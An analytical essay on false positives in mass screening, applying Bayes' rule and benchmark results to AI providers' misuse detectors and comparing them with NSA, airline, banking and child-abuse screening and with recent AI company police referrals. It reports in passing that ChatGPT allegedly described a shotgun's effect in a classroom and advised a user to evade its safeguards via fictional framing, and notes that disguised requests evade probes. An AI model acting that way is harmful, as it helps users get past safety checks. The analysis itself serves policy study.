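In July 2006, the security expert Bruce Schneier published *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, which included a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university. Rudmin applied Bayes' rule to the US National Security Agency's monitoring of calls and emails, assuming that 1,000 of the 300 million people in the United States were terrorists. If the monitoring identified 40% of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else, it would flag 400 terrorists and 30,000 innocent people, so 1.3% of those flagged would be terrorists. Identifying 70% of the terrorists would raise this share to 2.3%. Even if the system identified 90% and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, the share would be 23%.

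Rudmin called the system useless in all three cases, because a flag was less reliable than a coin flip. Several of Schneier's readers replied that this was the wrong comparison. A group chosen by coin flip would contain one terrorist per 300,000 people, the same rate as the whole population, while the NSA's list would contain one per 76. An agency that can investigate 30,000 people but not 300 million might find such a list very useful.

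One reader sketched how a team of about 30 people could cut the list to 3,000 in a year by reading the records, and then to 300 or 400 by collecting more data. The reader admitted to making up the numbers, but they illustrate a drawback of this approach, since only about 50 of the 1,000 terrorists are still on the final list. Another reader pointed out that whether a programme is worthwhile depends not only on its precision but also on how bad it is to miss a terrorist or suspect an innocent person. Others worried about what would happen to the 30,000.

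In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute made a more careful case against screening. They cite a calculation that a test with 99% accuracy would wrongly identify about 3 million Americans as potential terrorists. They also doubt that anyone could build such a test. Banks can learn to recognise card fraud from thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another, so there is no reliable pattern to learn.

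Jonas and Harper's main example is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, made soon after 9/11. He searched his records for people with certain characteristics, including religion and ethnicity, and narrowed the results to the 1,200 who seemed most dangerous. Five of them were among the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper describe this as a false-positive rate of more than 99%, but that is the share of people on the list who were not hijackers. Only about one in 250,000 innocent Americans was on the list, which would be a remarkably low rate for a real detector. Their better objection is that Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had worked, so his success is little evidence that his method would find the next group. His method also put nearly all the burden of its mistakes on Muslims.

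Jonas and Harper prefer to start from known suspects. The CIA knew before the September 11 attacks that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda, and one of them was in the San Diego phone book. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to investigate the contacts and other accounts of someone it has already caught misusing its models.

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered the critics in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007), his testimony to a US Senate committee. He argued that they had imagined a single test with serious consequences for everyone who failed it, whereas real systems screen in stages, and only the people flagged at one stage go on to the next. He also thought investigators could learn from events more common than attacks, such as identity theft and weapons purchases, and from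 experts who play the part of terrorists.

AI companies now train detectors in a similar way. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector made by the AI company Reflection. Its training data included over a million labelled passages, many from conversations in which one AI system tried to get another to help with cyberattacks. This solves the shortage of examples if real attackers behave like simulated ones, but that is hard to check because so few real attackers are known.

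Taipale's answer is also weaker for lone attackers, because his design finds people missed at an early stage by following their links to people caught later. He assumed that attacks large enough to threaten a country still needed some organisation, but the attackers in Righetti's biological model work in groups of one to five, so there may be no links to follow.

### Checking in stages

A second check can greatly improve precision. Suppose that, like the first, it flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of harmless people, and that its mistakes are independent. Harmless people flagged by the first check are then no more likely than other harmless people to be flagged by the second. Under these assumptions, a second flag multiplies the odds that someone is an attacker by another 900.

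| | Attackers on the list | Harmless people on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After one check | 90 | 1 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| After a second, independent check | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| After a second check that repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| After a second check that makes all the same mistakes | 90 | 1 million | 1 in 11,000 |

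The last two rows show what happens when the checks share errors. A vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a dangerous virus may set off the first check because of the words in the question. A second program that reads the same words will often make the same mistake, and so may a human reviewer. The second check needs different evidence to be close to independent, such as whether the person works in a laboratory. The provider may have to identify the user to find that out, so better precision can require more intrusive monitoring.

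Anthropic's systems provide some evidence that different classifiers make the same errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single classifier refused 0.038% of real requests. When another classifier screened requests first and passed on only about 10% of them, refusals fell only to 0.036%. If the two had made independent errors, refusals would have fallen to roughly 0.004%. The comparison is rough because the main classifier also changed, and the first stage was meant to save computing power. But it suggests that the first classifier flagged almost everything the second would have refused.

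Two detectors of different kinds share fewer errors than two of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a *probe*, a small program that reads the AI model's internal activity while the model answers. On attempted attacks, scores from the probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than scores from two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers.

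A second stage can also dismiss real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports tests in which an AI model reviewed alarms about network break-ins. In some arrangements, the model reduced the share of attacks detected from 53% to between 30% and 41%. In the best one, it reduced false alarms from 13.3 a day to 3.3 without dismissing any attack the first stage had found. That arrangement gave the model more of the evidence about each attack and fewer false alarms to sort through.

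Another way to raise precision is to screen only people who are more likely to be attackers. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that doctors test patients with symptoms of a rare disease, rather than everyone, because the disease is much more common among those patients. Suppose 80 of the 100 attackers are among the 10 million users who ask detailed questions about virology. If a provider checked only those users and left the other 990 million alone, the same detector would flag 72 attackers and 10,000 harmless people, a precision of one in 140.

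However, a detector usually makes more mistakes in a group like this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. The detectors wrongly flagged about 0.1% to 2% of ordinary short requests, but about 5% to 25% of legitimate questions about security. If the virology detector wrongly flagged 5% of the people in the smaller group, it would flag 500,000 people, and the precision would fall to one in 7,000, only slightly better than checking everyone once.

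### What recent tests found

The false-positive rate of 0.1% in these examples is lower than most detectors achieve in published tests. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared 11 systems on BELLS, a benchmark of harmless and harmful requests, some of them disguised. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated sessions in which AI agents carried out tasks. In some sessions, the user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps.

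| Detector | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether a request is harmful (Mariaccia and colleagues) | 87% of requests | 1.5% of requests |
| Google DeepMind's preferred probe (Kramár and colleagues) | 91% of short, undisguised requests | 0.7% of ordinary requests, 6.7% of legitimate security questions |
| Reflection's probe (Alfano and colleagues) | 93% of harmful passages | Set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions |
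| A monitor that reads the whole session (Pramod and colleagues) | 96% of sessions with a split-up goal | Up to 10% of sessions |
| Anthropic's classifiers in real use (Cunningham and colleagues) | Unknown for real attackers | 0.05% of all requests, harmful or not |

The rows show how far most detectors are from being able to screen a billion people. If GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.5% of them, that would be 15 million people. The tests used different cases, so the rows don't rank the detectors.

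General AI models did better on BELLS than specialised safety products. The six general models that Mariaccia and colleagues tested caught every plainly worded request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One product, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of disguised requests but almost none of the plain ones, apparently because it had learned to recognise familiar disguises rather than harmful content. The main results table seems to swap these two figures, judging by the breakdown by subject. Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't test the large AI companies' own monitors.

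Pramod and colleagues warn that misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks. Researchers often summarise a detector with a score called AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Pramod and colleagues tested several monitors that scored above 0.95 out of 1, but they caution against treating these scores as evidence that the monitors are ready for real traffic.

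*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that had a fairly high AUC, 0.879, but raised mostly false alarms. Only 7.6% of its flags were correct when 2% of cases were attacks, and only 0.4% were correct when 0.1% of cases were attacks. By Bayes' rule, both results mean that a flag multiplied the odds of an attack by about four. If one case in 10 million were an attack, the same fourfold increase would give a flagged case only about a one in 2.5 million chance of being an attack. The share of correct flags also depended on which harmless cases were included. With attacks still at 2%, it was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were difficult.

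Detection is difficult even when misuse is fairly common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that about 8% of real requests are malicious in a broad sense, and tests whether AI models can recognise harmful behaviour before it happens. None of the models met its standard, which was to catch at least three-quarters of the harmful cases with at least 70% of flags correct.

Anthropic's published rate is much lower than those in the benchmarks, and it has fallen. An earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added refusals in 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 of them. The newer system's rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic. Its narrow subject helps keep the rate low, since most people never ask about anything close to a weapon of mass destruction.

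But 0.05% is a share of requests, not of people. Someone who makes 1,000 requests a year would have a 39% chance of being flagged at least once if every request carried the same risk. In practice, flags probably cluster among people such as biologists, so fewer people are flagged, but some are flagged many times. A provider that wants to investigate people, not just block answers, needs to know the rate per person.

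Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on the purpose of the monitoring. Pramod and colleagues found in tests that most monitors flagged 28% to 48% of sessions in which the AI immediately refused the harmful request. They count these flags as mistakes because nothing harmful was going to happen. That makes sense for automated blocking. But a provider looking for dangerous people might want to know about someone who asked for help with an attack, even if the model refused.

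Sensitivity, the share of real attacks a monitor catches, is harder to measure than the false alarm rate, because a test can include only the attacks its designers thought of. Google DeepMind's preferred probe missed about 9% of plain requests for help with cyberattacks, but 42% of those that an AI model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Anthropic paid people to try to defeat its newest system, and in about 1,700 hours they found one serious weakness. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure what share of real attackers the system would catch.

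### When to act on a flag

An alarm can be useful even when most of its alerts are false. As Scientific American points out, most fire alarms are false, but people still leave the building because going outside is a minor inconvenience and staying in a fire can kill them.

This reasoning can be made exact. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged person is a real attacker, *C* the cost of acting against a harmless person, and *B* the benefit of acting against a real attacker. Acting is worthwhile on average if the expected benefit, *q* × *B*, is greater than the expected cost, (1 − *q*) × *C*. Rearranging gives:

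act if *q* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

Suppose a police visit to a harmless person does $10,000 of harm, counting police time, distress and the occasional visit that goes badly wrong, and that stopping an attacker is worth $20 billion. The $20 billion is roughly the expected harm from someone with a one in a thousand chance of starting an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, with each life valued as in Righetti's estimate. A visit is then justified if the chance that the person is an attacker is above about one in two million.

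After one check, a flagged person has a one in 11,000 chance of being an attacker, so the rule would send the police to all million people on the list. It would even send them to the 999,000 people the second check cleared. Nine of those people are attackers, or one in 111,000, which is still well above the threshold.

The rule might send the police to people who had not been flagged. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are 30 times as likely to attempt an attack as people without science degrees. If biologists in this example were 30 times as likely as the average user to be attackers, each would have a one in 333,000 chance of being one, and the rule would send the police to all of them before they had typed anything.

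This result comes from problems with the numbers and from using expected value alone to decide whom the police should visit, not from an error in the algebra.

The estimate of *B* is too high for the rest of the example. If 100 attackers each accounted for $20 billion of expected harm a year, the total would be $2 trillion, 20 times Righetti's estimate of $100 billion for the harm that AI adds. Using Righetti's estimate, the average attacker accounts for $1 billion, and the threshold rises to one in 100,000. The rule would then leave alone the people cleared by the second check, though only narrowly.

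*B* must also count only the harm that the visit itself prevents. The provider may already have blocked the help that the attacker needed, or officers may find nothing illegal and leave. If only one visit in ten to a real attacker prevented the attack, *B* would fall to $100 million and the threshold would rise to one in 10,000, so a single flag would no longer be enough to justify a visit.

The estimate of *C* is probably too low for a programme on this scale, because the harm from each false alarm grows with the number of false alarms. One mistaken visit may do $10,000 of harm, but a million would take officers away from other crimes and frighten many people who were never visited. Officers who had made thousands of pointless visits would also start to treat them as a formality, as Axelsson expected of people who watch alarms.

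Even with better estimates, *B* and the threshold would depend heavily on assumptions about the worst attacks, as expected harm does. A person's protection from the police would therefore depend on someone's guess about an epidemic that has never happened. Even if the guess were right, many people would object to visits on such weak evidence, because they think the police need a reason to suspect the particular person.

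American law partly reflects this view. Jonas and Harper cite a case in which the Supreme Court allowed an officer to stop and search men who had repeatedly walked past a shop window and looked in. Their behaviour was consistent with planning a robbery, and innocent people don't commonly behave that way. Taipale replies that suspicion is always a matter of probability, and that the Court has accepted profiles of drug couriers as grounds for stopping people. But he too thinks a computer's flag should lead only to further investigation, and should never count as proof or automatically trigger serious consequences.

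The rule is more reliable for mild responses. Suppose that having an employee read a harmless person's flagged conversation costs $10 in staff time and lost privacy. Reading flagged conversations after one check is then worthwhile if *B* is above about $111,000, and almost any estimate of the harm from a mass-casualty attack would exceed that. A police visit after the same check is worthwhile only if *B* is more than $111 million, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is.

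For police visits and other serious steps, a sensible safeguard is a minimum precision that no estimate of *B* can lower. This minimum will sometimes protect a real attacker. If it were 50%, the police could not act even after two independent checks, because about 12 of every 13 people on the list would still be innocent. They would need another kind of evidence, such as an order for dangerous materials.

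## What earlier mass-screening programmes found

Governments have long screened whole populations for terrorists, money launderers and people who share images of child abuse. Four such programmes have enough records to compare alarms with results. In all four, somebody keeps data about ordinary people or passes it on, so the programmes resemble the higher levels of AI monitoring more than they resemble automated blocking.

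### American telephone records

From late 2001 until 2015, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of nearly all the calls that certain American telephone companies handled. The records included the two numbers and the time and length of the call, but not the conversation or the callers' names. The NSA kept them for five years. The fullest public account of the results is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government watchdog that had access to classified files.

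NSA analysts began each search of the phone records with a number that already had a suspected link to terrorism, rather than searching all the records for suspicious patterns. They then looked up that number's contacts, their contacts, and those contacts' contacts. Analysts used about 300 starting numbers in 2012. If every number has 75 new contacts, one search reaches more than 420,000 numbers, and 300 searches reach over 120 million.

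After the programme became public in 2013, officials listed 54 successes for this and another surveillance programme. Telephone records had played a part in 12. The Board examined all 12 and sorted them by what the records had contributed, counting some cases more than once.

| What the telephone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
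| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Arguably helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The best-known case was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier it was already watching. The telephone records later supplied a number for one of the plotters, but the FBI already knew about him.

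The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, though the FBI had investigated him years earlier and his number had come up in other cases. New America's *Do NSA’s Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* puts the money at $8,500. Officials had defended the database mainly for its speed, but the same paper reports that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping his phone.

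New America, a think tank, also studied 225 people whom American authorities had charged with or linked to jihadist terrorism since 9/11. Based on public sources, the telephone records helped start the investigations of at most four of them (1.8%), who may just be Moalin and the three men convicted with him. Public sources don't show what started the investigation in 28% of the cases, so the true share could be higher.

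Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, objects that the study could miss the NSA's successes because the agency works mainly abroad, its successes may never lead to an American trial, and prosecutors usually avoid revealing its role. Wittes adds that information can matter long after a case begins. These are good objections to New America's percentage, but they are weaker against the Board's findings, because the Board saw secret material and considered every stage of an investigation.

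In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one, in which the telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to its targets. The New York Times reported in 2020, citing a later study by the Board, that the narrower programme had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. In one case the FBI looked into a person and took no further action, and in the other it opened a foreign intelligence investigation.

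Mueller and Stewart put the losses from 9/11 at $200 billion. At that figure, the programme would have recovered its $100 million cost if it had cut the chance of one such attack over those four years by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. A list of cases could not rule out a benefit that small. The Board objected to the original programme because it gave the government a record of nearly everyone's contacts, and justifying that burden required strong evidence of results.

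### European airline passengers

Under a 2016 European Union directive, airlines send national police units the booking details of everyone who flies into or out of the EU, including the route, luggage and means of payment. Software compares these details with lists of wanted people and with patterns typical of offenders, such as an unusually long and expensive route.

The European Commission (2020) reviewed the system's early results. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers. Staff checked these matches by hand and referred 0.11% of passengers to the police or other authorities. For every million passengers, staff checked 5,900 matches and referred 1,100 people, so they ruled out about four in five matches. The rates in 2018 were lower, at 0.25% and 0.04%.

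A system that picked 0.11% of passengers at random would refer just as few people, so the small share of referrals does not show that the system is well targeted, as the Commission takes it to. To judge the targeting, the Commission would need to know how many of the people referred turned out to be offenders, and in some countries the police rarely tell the passenger units what happened next.

Figures from Austria suggest that the share may be small. According to epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, which cites an official answer, the Austrian unit received 7.6 million records in its first few months. It had about 490 matches a day but only 51 confirmed matches in the whole period, and airport staff stepped in 30 times. Roughly one match in every 700 to 1,000 was confirmed, depending on whether the count began in February or March. epicenter.works campaigns against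 the system. Austria also probably used a stricter definition of "confirmed" than the Commission, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

The Commission's success stories are more impressive than the NSA's. In one, police wanted four gang members for the kidnapping and attempted murder of a 17-year-old. Booking data showed that one was on a flight from Asia, and officers arrested him when he landed. They found his car at the airport, and its navigation system led them to the victim's body. Other cases involved people the police hadn't previously suspected, but the Commission's examples of useful patterns come mostly from trafficking and money laundering, crimes common enough for investigators to learn how offenders travel.

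The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, upheld the directive in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), but only on a narrow reading. The Court held that because the system produced a "fairly substantial number of 'false positives'", its suitability depends essentially on human checks, which must follow clear criteria. It barred self-learning software that can change those criteria without human review. It also ruled that authorities can keep everyone's data for six months, but not for the five years the directive allowed. After six months they need objective evidence of a risk connected with the particular passenger.

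### Suspicious transactions

American banks report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, which received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 their systems produced about 16 million alerts. After reviewing them, the banks filed 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked follow-ups, investigators followed up a median of 4% of reports. If that share applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up.

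The same banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent $2.4 billion on these and related duties, or about $94,000 for each of some 25,600 follow-ups. This overstates the cost of suspicious transaction reports, because the money also paid for enforcing sanctions and for 5.2 million routine reports of large cash transactions.

The 4% probably understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. A report may help a case years later without the bank finding out. For *Anti-Money Laundering*, the US Government Accountability Office (2020) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 70% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is good evidence that the database is useful, but it doesn't show that each additional report is. Neither survey measured how much crime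 the reports prevented.

Banks also have a reason to report too much. A regulator may fine a bank that fails to report a money launderer, while a needless report takes only some staff time. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that raising the fines can make the reports less informative, because banks file so many that the authorities can't tell which ones matter. A law that punished AI companies only for missed attackers would give them the same incentive to over-report.

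### Child sexual abuse material

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, passes those reports to the police. It received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from a change that let companies combine related reports, so the totals are a poor measure of the amount of abuse.

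AI companies contribute a growing number of these reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 between January and June 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 reports covered 126,226 pieces of content. OpenAI says it may report one user or image several times, so the number of reports isn't a count of offenders.

Police forces differ widely in the share of reports they find relevant. Germany's federal police received about 205,700 through NCMEC in 2024 and judged that 48% involved nothing criminal under German law. Irish police confirmed abuse material in 20% of 4,192 referrals in 2020 and classed 11% as false alarms, according to police figures published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The rest were neither confirmed nor classed as false alarms, so an unconfirmed report isn't necessarily mistaken.

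Even the lower of these rates is far above what anyone could expect from a search for mass murderers. One reason is that crimes involving illegal images are much more common than mass murder. Another is that matching a known image is simpler than inferring what someone intends. Someone has already judged the original image illegal, so the software only has to recognise a copy. Possessing the image is usually a crime whatever the person plans to do with it, and a reviewer can settle most doubts by opening the file. A question about growing a virus has no known original to match, and people may ask it for harmless or harmful reasons.

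Screening for child abuse images becomes less reliable when it has to go beyond known images. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, as The New York Times reported the following year. The picture was new, so the software had to classify it by its content instead of matching it to a known image, but whether it was abusive depended on why the father had taken it.

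Matching could still be useful against some AI misuse. A provider can look for the genetic sequence of a listed pathogen, the code of known malware or the payment details of a banned user. A determined attacker can change some of these, but matching is less likely to flag innocent people than a system that looks for suspicious-sounding questions.

### What a low yield can mean

The telephone programme found no plots. There may have been few to find, the programme may have been bad at finding them, or it may have deterred plotters. Whether the programme was worth having depends on which explanation is right.

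When attacks are rare, the number of plots found barely helps to decide between the first two explanations. Suppose that one plot occurs every seven years on average. A programme that detects half of all plots would have a 61% chance of finding none in seven years, and one that detects a twentieth would have a 95% chance, so finding none would be unsurprising in either case. If there were 100 plots a year, the first programme would find about 350 in seven years and the second about 35, which would make them easy to tell apart.

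Attacks that the programme missed are more informative. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board points out that the telephone records gave no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square. A programme that detected half of all plots would have only a 12.5% chance of missing three in a row, compared with 86% for one that detected one in twenty. Three cases are a small sample, and no telephone database can detect a plotter who makes no revealing calls, although that is also a weakness of the programme.

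Screeners can look for missed cases by checking a random sample of people whom the system didn't flag. Banks could do this for fraud, but it wouldn't work for mass-casualty attackers because they are too rare. If 100 of a billion users were attackers, a random sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of including even one.

Deterrence is the hardest explanation to test, but it can't account for much of the telephone programme's low yield, because the government kept the programme secret for most of its life. Some terrorists no doubt assumed that somebody was monitoring their calls, but they would have assumed that without this database.

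The other three programmes are public, so they may well deter people. For common crimes, researchers could test this by staggering a measure's introduction, as with ransomware, but they would also have to check whether offenders had moved elsewhere. A money launderer who switches from banks to cryptocurrency reduces the number of suspicious bank transfers without committing less crime.

No such comparison is possible for attacks that have never happened, but even a tiny deterrent effect may be enough to justify a programme. By Righetti's $100 billion estimate, a system that never caught anyone would still break even at $1 per user if it deterred 1% of the harm. Neither providers nor critics can show whether monitoring has this effect. Any estimate of deterrence therefore has to be stated openly as an assumption, and it shouldn't be the only reason the benefit exceeds the cost.

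### The case for the defence

Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with its view of the telephone programme. Brand argued that the records were valuable mainly because they would be available at once in an emergency, so their worth might become clear only when the next large plot came. Cook thought the majority gave too much weight to foiled attacks. She argued that a tool that rules out false leads saves time when it matters most, and can protect privacy by letting investigators leave people alone. She also stressed that humans had looked at fewer than one in a million people's records.

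Officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which can be worth having even if there is never a burglary or a fire. The comparison is fair for a new, untested system, but by 2014 there had been several attempted attacks, and the programme had not detected them.

Brand also cited officials who believed the records could have helped prevent 9/11. In early 2000 one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't know where he was. The Board's majority replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have asked American telephone companies who was calling it. I think the majority's argument is stronger, because the government needed the records of only one number and the companies already had them.

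The defenders have a stronger case for using the data after an attack. Wittes illustrates this with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Once the FBI had identified the bombers, their telephone contacts could have helped show whether they had accomplices still at large or links to a foreign group. He does not present this as a known use of the database. The European Commission describes real cases in which police used old booking data to unravel criminal networks and gather evidence for trials.

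Stored AI conversations could be even more valuable after a biological attack. Investigators might learn from them which virus the attacker had worked on, whether there was more of it and who else was involved, and a day gained early in an epidemic could save many lives. This is a reason to keep some conversations for a while, but a weaker reason to keep everyone's for years, since investigators would mostly want the recent records of a suspect they had already identified. The suspect might also have used a model that keeps no records.

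### What the useful results had in common

In most of the successes, investigators used software to search for something they already had, such as a wanted man's name, a suspect's telephone number or an illegal image. The programmes were much worse at identifying dangerous people who weren't already suspects, except in crimes like smuggling, where there were many past offenders to learn from. This supports Jonas and Harper's argument for starting from known suspects, such as users whom a provider has already banned.

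A useful result also has to be one that investigators couldn't have obtained more easily. The telephone records look productive in the government's list of 12 successes, but almost worthless once the Board excludes what the FBI had found by other means. Similarly, an AI company that reports banning a dangerous user should also say whether its model had already refused to help and whether the police already knew about the person.

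The systems could also have been smaller. Brand and Cook wanted to keep the telephone programme but agreed that the NSA should stop looking at the third ring of contacts and delete records sooner. Brand expected no loss of operational value, partly because of what officials had told the Board. If each number has 75 new contacts, dropping the third ring cuts the reach of one search from more than 420,000 numbers to fewer than 6,000.

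Finally, screeners need to learn how their cases turned out. Passenger units told the Commission that they needed this feedback to improve their searches, but the police often withheld it, citing confidentiality or unfinished investigations. Without it, a unit can't tell whether a pattern finds smugglers or only people with unusual travel plans.

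## What AI companies have reported to the police

AI companies now pass some users' conversations to the police, but the record of such reporting (Level 4) is still short. The best-documented cases involve shootings and threats. One of them, which OpenAI did not report, shaped the current rules.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager. Employees reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but made no report. An OpenAI vice president later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

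In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered she had used a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed.

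O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since adopted more flexible criteria, under which it would now report the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary dated the work on these criteria to "several months" before the letter, so at least some of it came before the shooting. OpenAI apparently did not recheck the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. A provider that lowers its reporting threshold could recheck the accounts it recently banned, which are far fewer than all its users' accounts.

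The software flagged the account, so a better classifier would not have helped here. The failures came later, in the decision not to call the police and in the search for new accounts. Even if software flags 90% of dangerous people, the police hear about only 45% when reviewers report half of those flagged.

The new rule may still be less effective than it seems. Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later. The police would have needed grounds to act, and their action would have needed a lasting effect. The rule would also require OpenAI to report other accounts that looked equally worrying. If OpenAI banned 500 such users in 2025, it would have had to report all 500 to be sure of including the shooter.

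The model itself may also have failed. *Parliament to address AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026) says the magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had vividly described to her how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. ChatGPT had also reportedly advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes new limits that OpenAI announced in October on what ChatGPT will discuss. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's reason for asking, so historians and journalists will get less information too. It will also be able to end a conversation when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend an account after this happens several times.

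### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI published its looser criteria in April 2026 and made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It now seems to contact the police about conversations more often than governments request them. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. The referrals came at more than five times the rate of those requests. The comparison is rough, because government requests may have increased since then and the 75 exclude national security requests, which OpenAI can report only as a range from 0 to 249.

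OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo followed the two links it gave as evidence. One leads to a report about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer, aged 36. He is accused of using ChatGPT for two months to talk about killing his son, who is eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. A court released the farmer on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

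Those dates put his arrest at around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so his case is probably not one of the 200. The man denies the accusation through his lawyer, who objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Sending only the user's messages discloses less of the conversation, but the replies might show whether he was writing a story or whether the model had encouraged him.

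Three other numbers would make the 200 much more informative.

The first is how many flagged accounts OpenAI's staff reviewed. If they reviewed 400, they reported half of them. If they reviewed 400,000, they reported only about one in 2,000, but they also read the private conversations of many people who posed no danger.

Another missing figure is the share of referrals that turned out to be well founded. The share would not have to be high to pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose that a police visit does $10,000 of harm to a harmless person, as in the earlier example, and that one visit in ten to a real attacker prevents a murder. If a life is worth $8.75 million, the average benefit of visiting an attacker is $875,000, and visits break even when about 1.1% of the people visited are attackers. Out of 200 people visited, at least three would have to be attackers. A minimum precision like the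 one proposed earlier would require a far higher share, but nobody can apply either standard without knowing the actual figure.

For shootings, a provider such as OpenAI can estimate how many attackers it missed. When the police name an attacker, the provider can check whether that person had an account and how its system handled the account. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account this way. A provider could run the same check on everyone charged with a mass shooting in a given year. Some attackers will have used false names, but the result would still be a rough measure of the system's sensitivity in real use, which the benchmarks can't supply.

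OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. Rijo notes that the company has committed to sharing "meaningful findings" and relevant data but has not said which figures it will include.

### An arrest in Florida

Anthropic's best-known report to the police concerns a woman in Florida. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case from the arrest report and local news. On 26 September 2026 she allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the investigators, Anthropic's software flagged the messages and its reviewers contacted the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge. She later said she used AI like a "diary".

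The court set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. Early reports said that Anthropic had not commented publicly, so the account of how it found the messages comes from the police. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data when it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a report that counts hers as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

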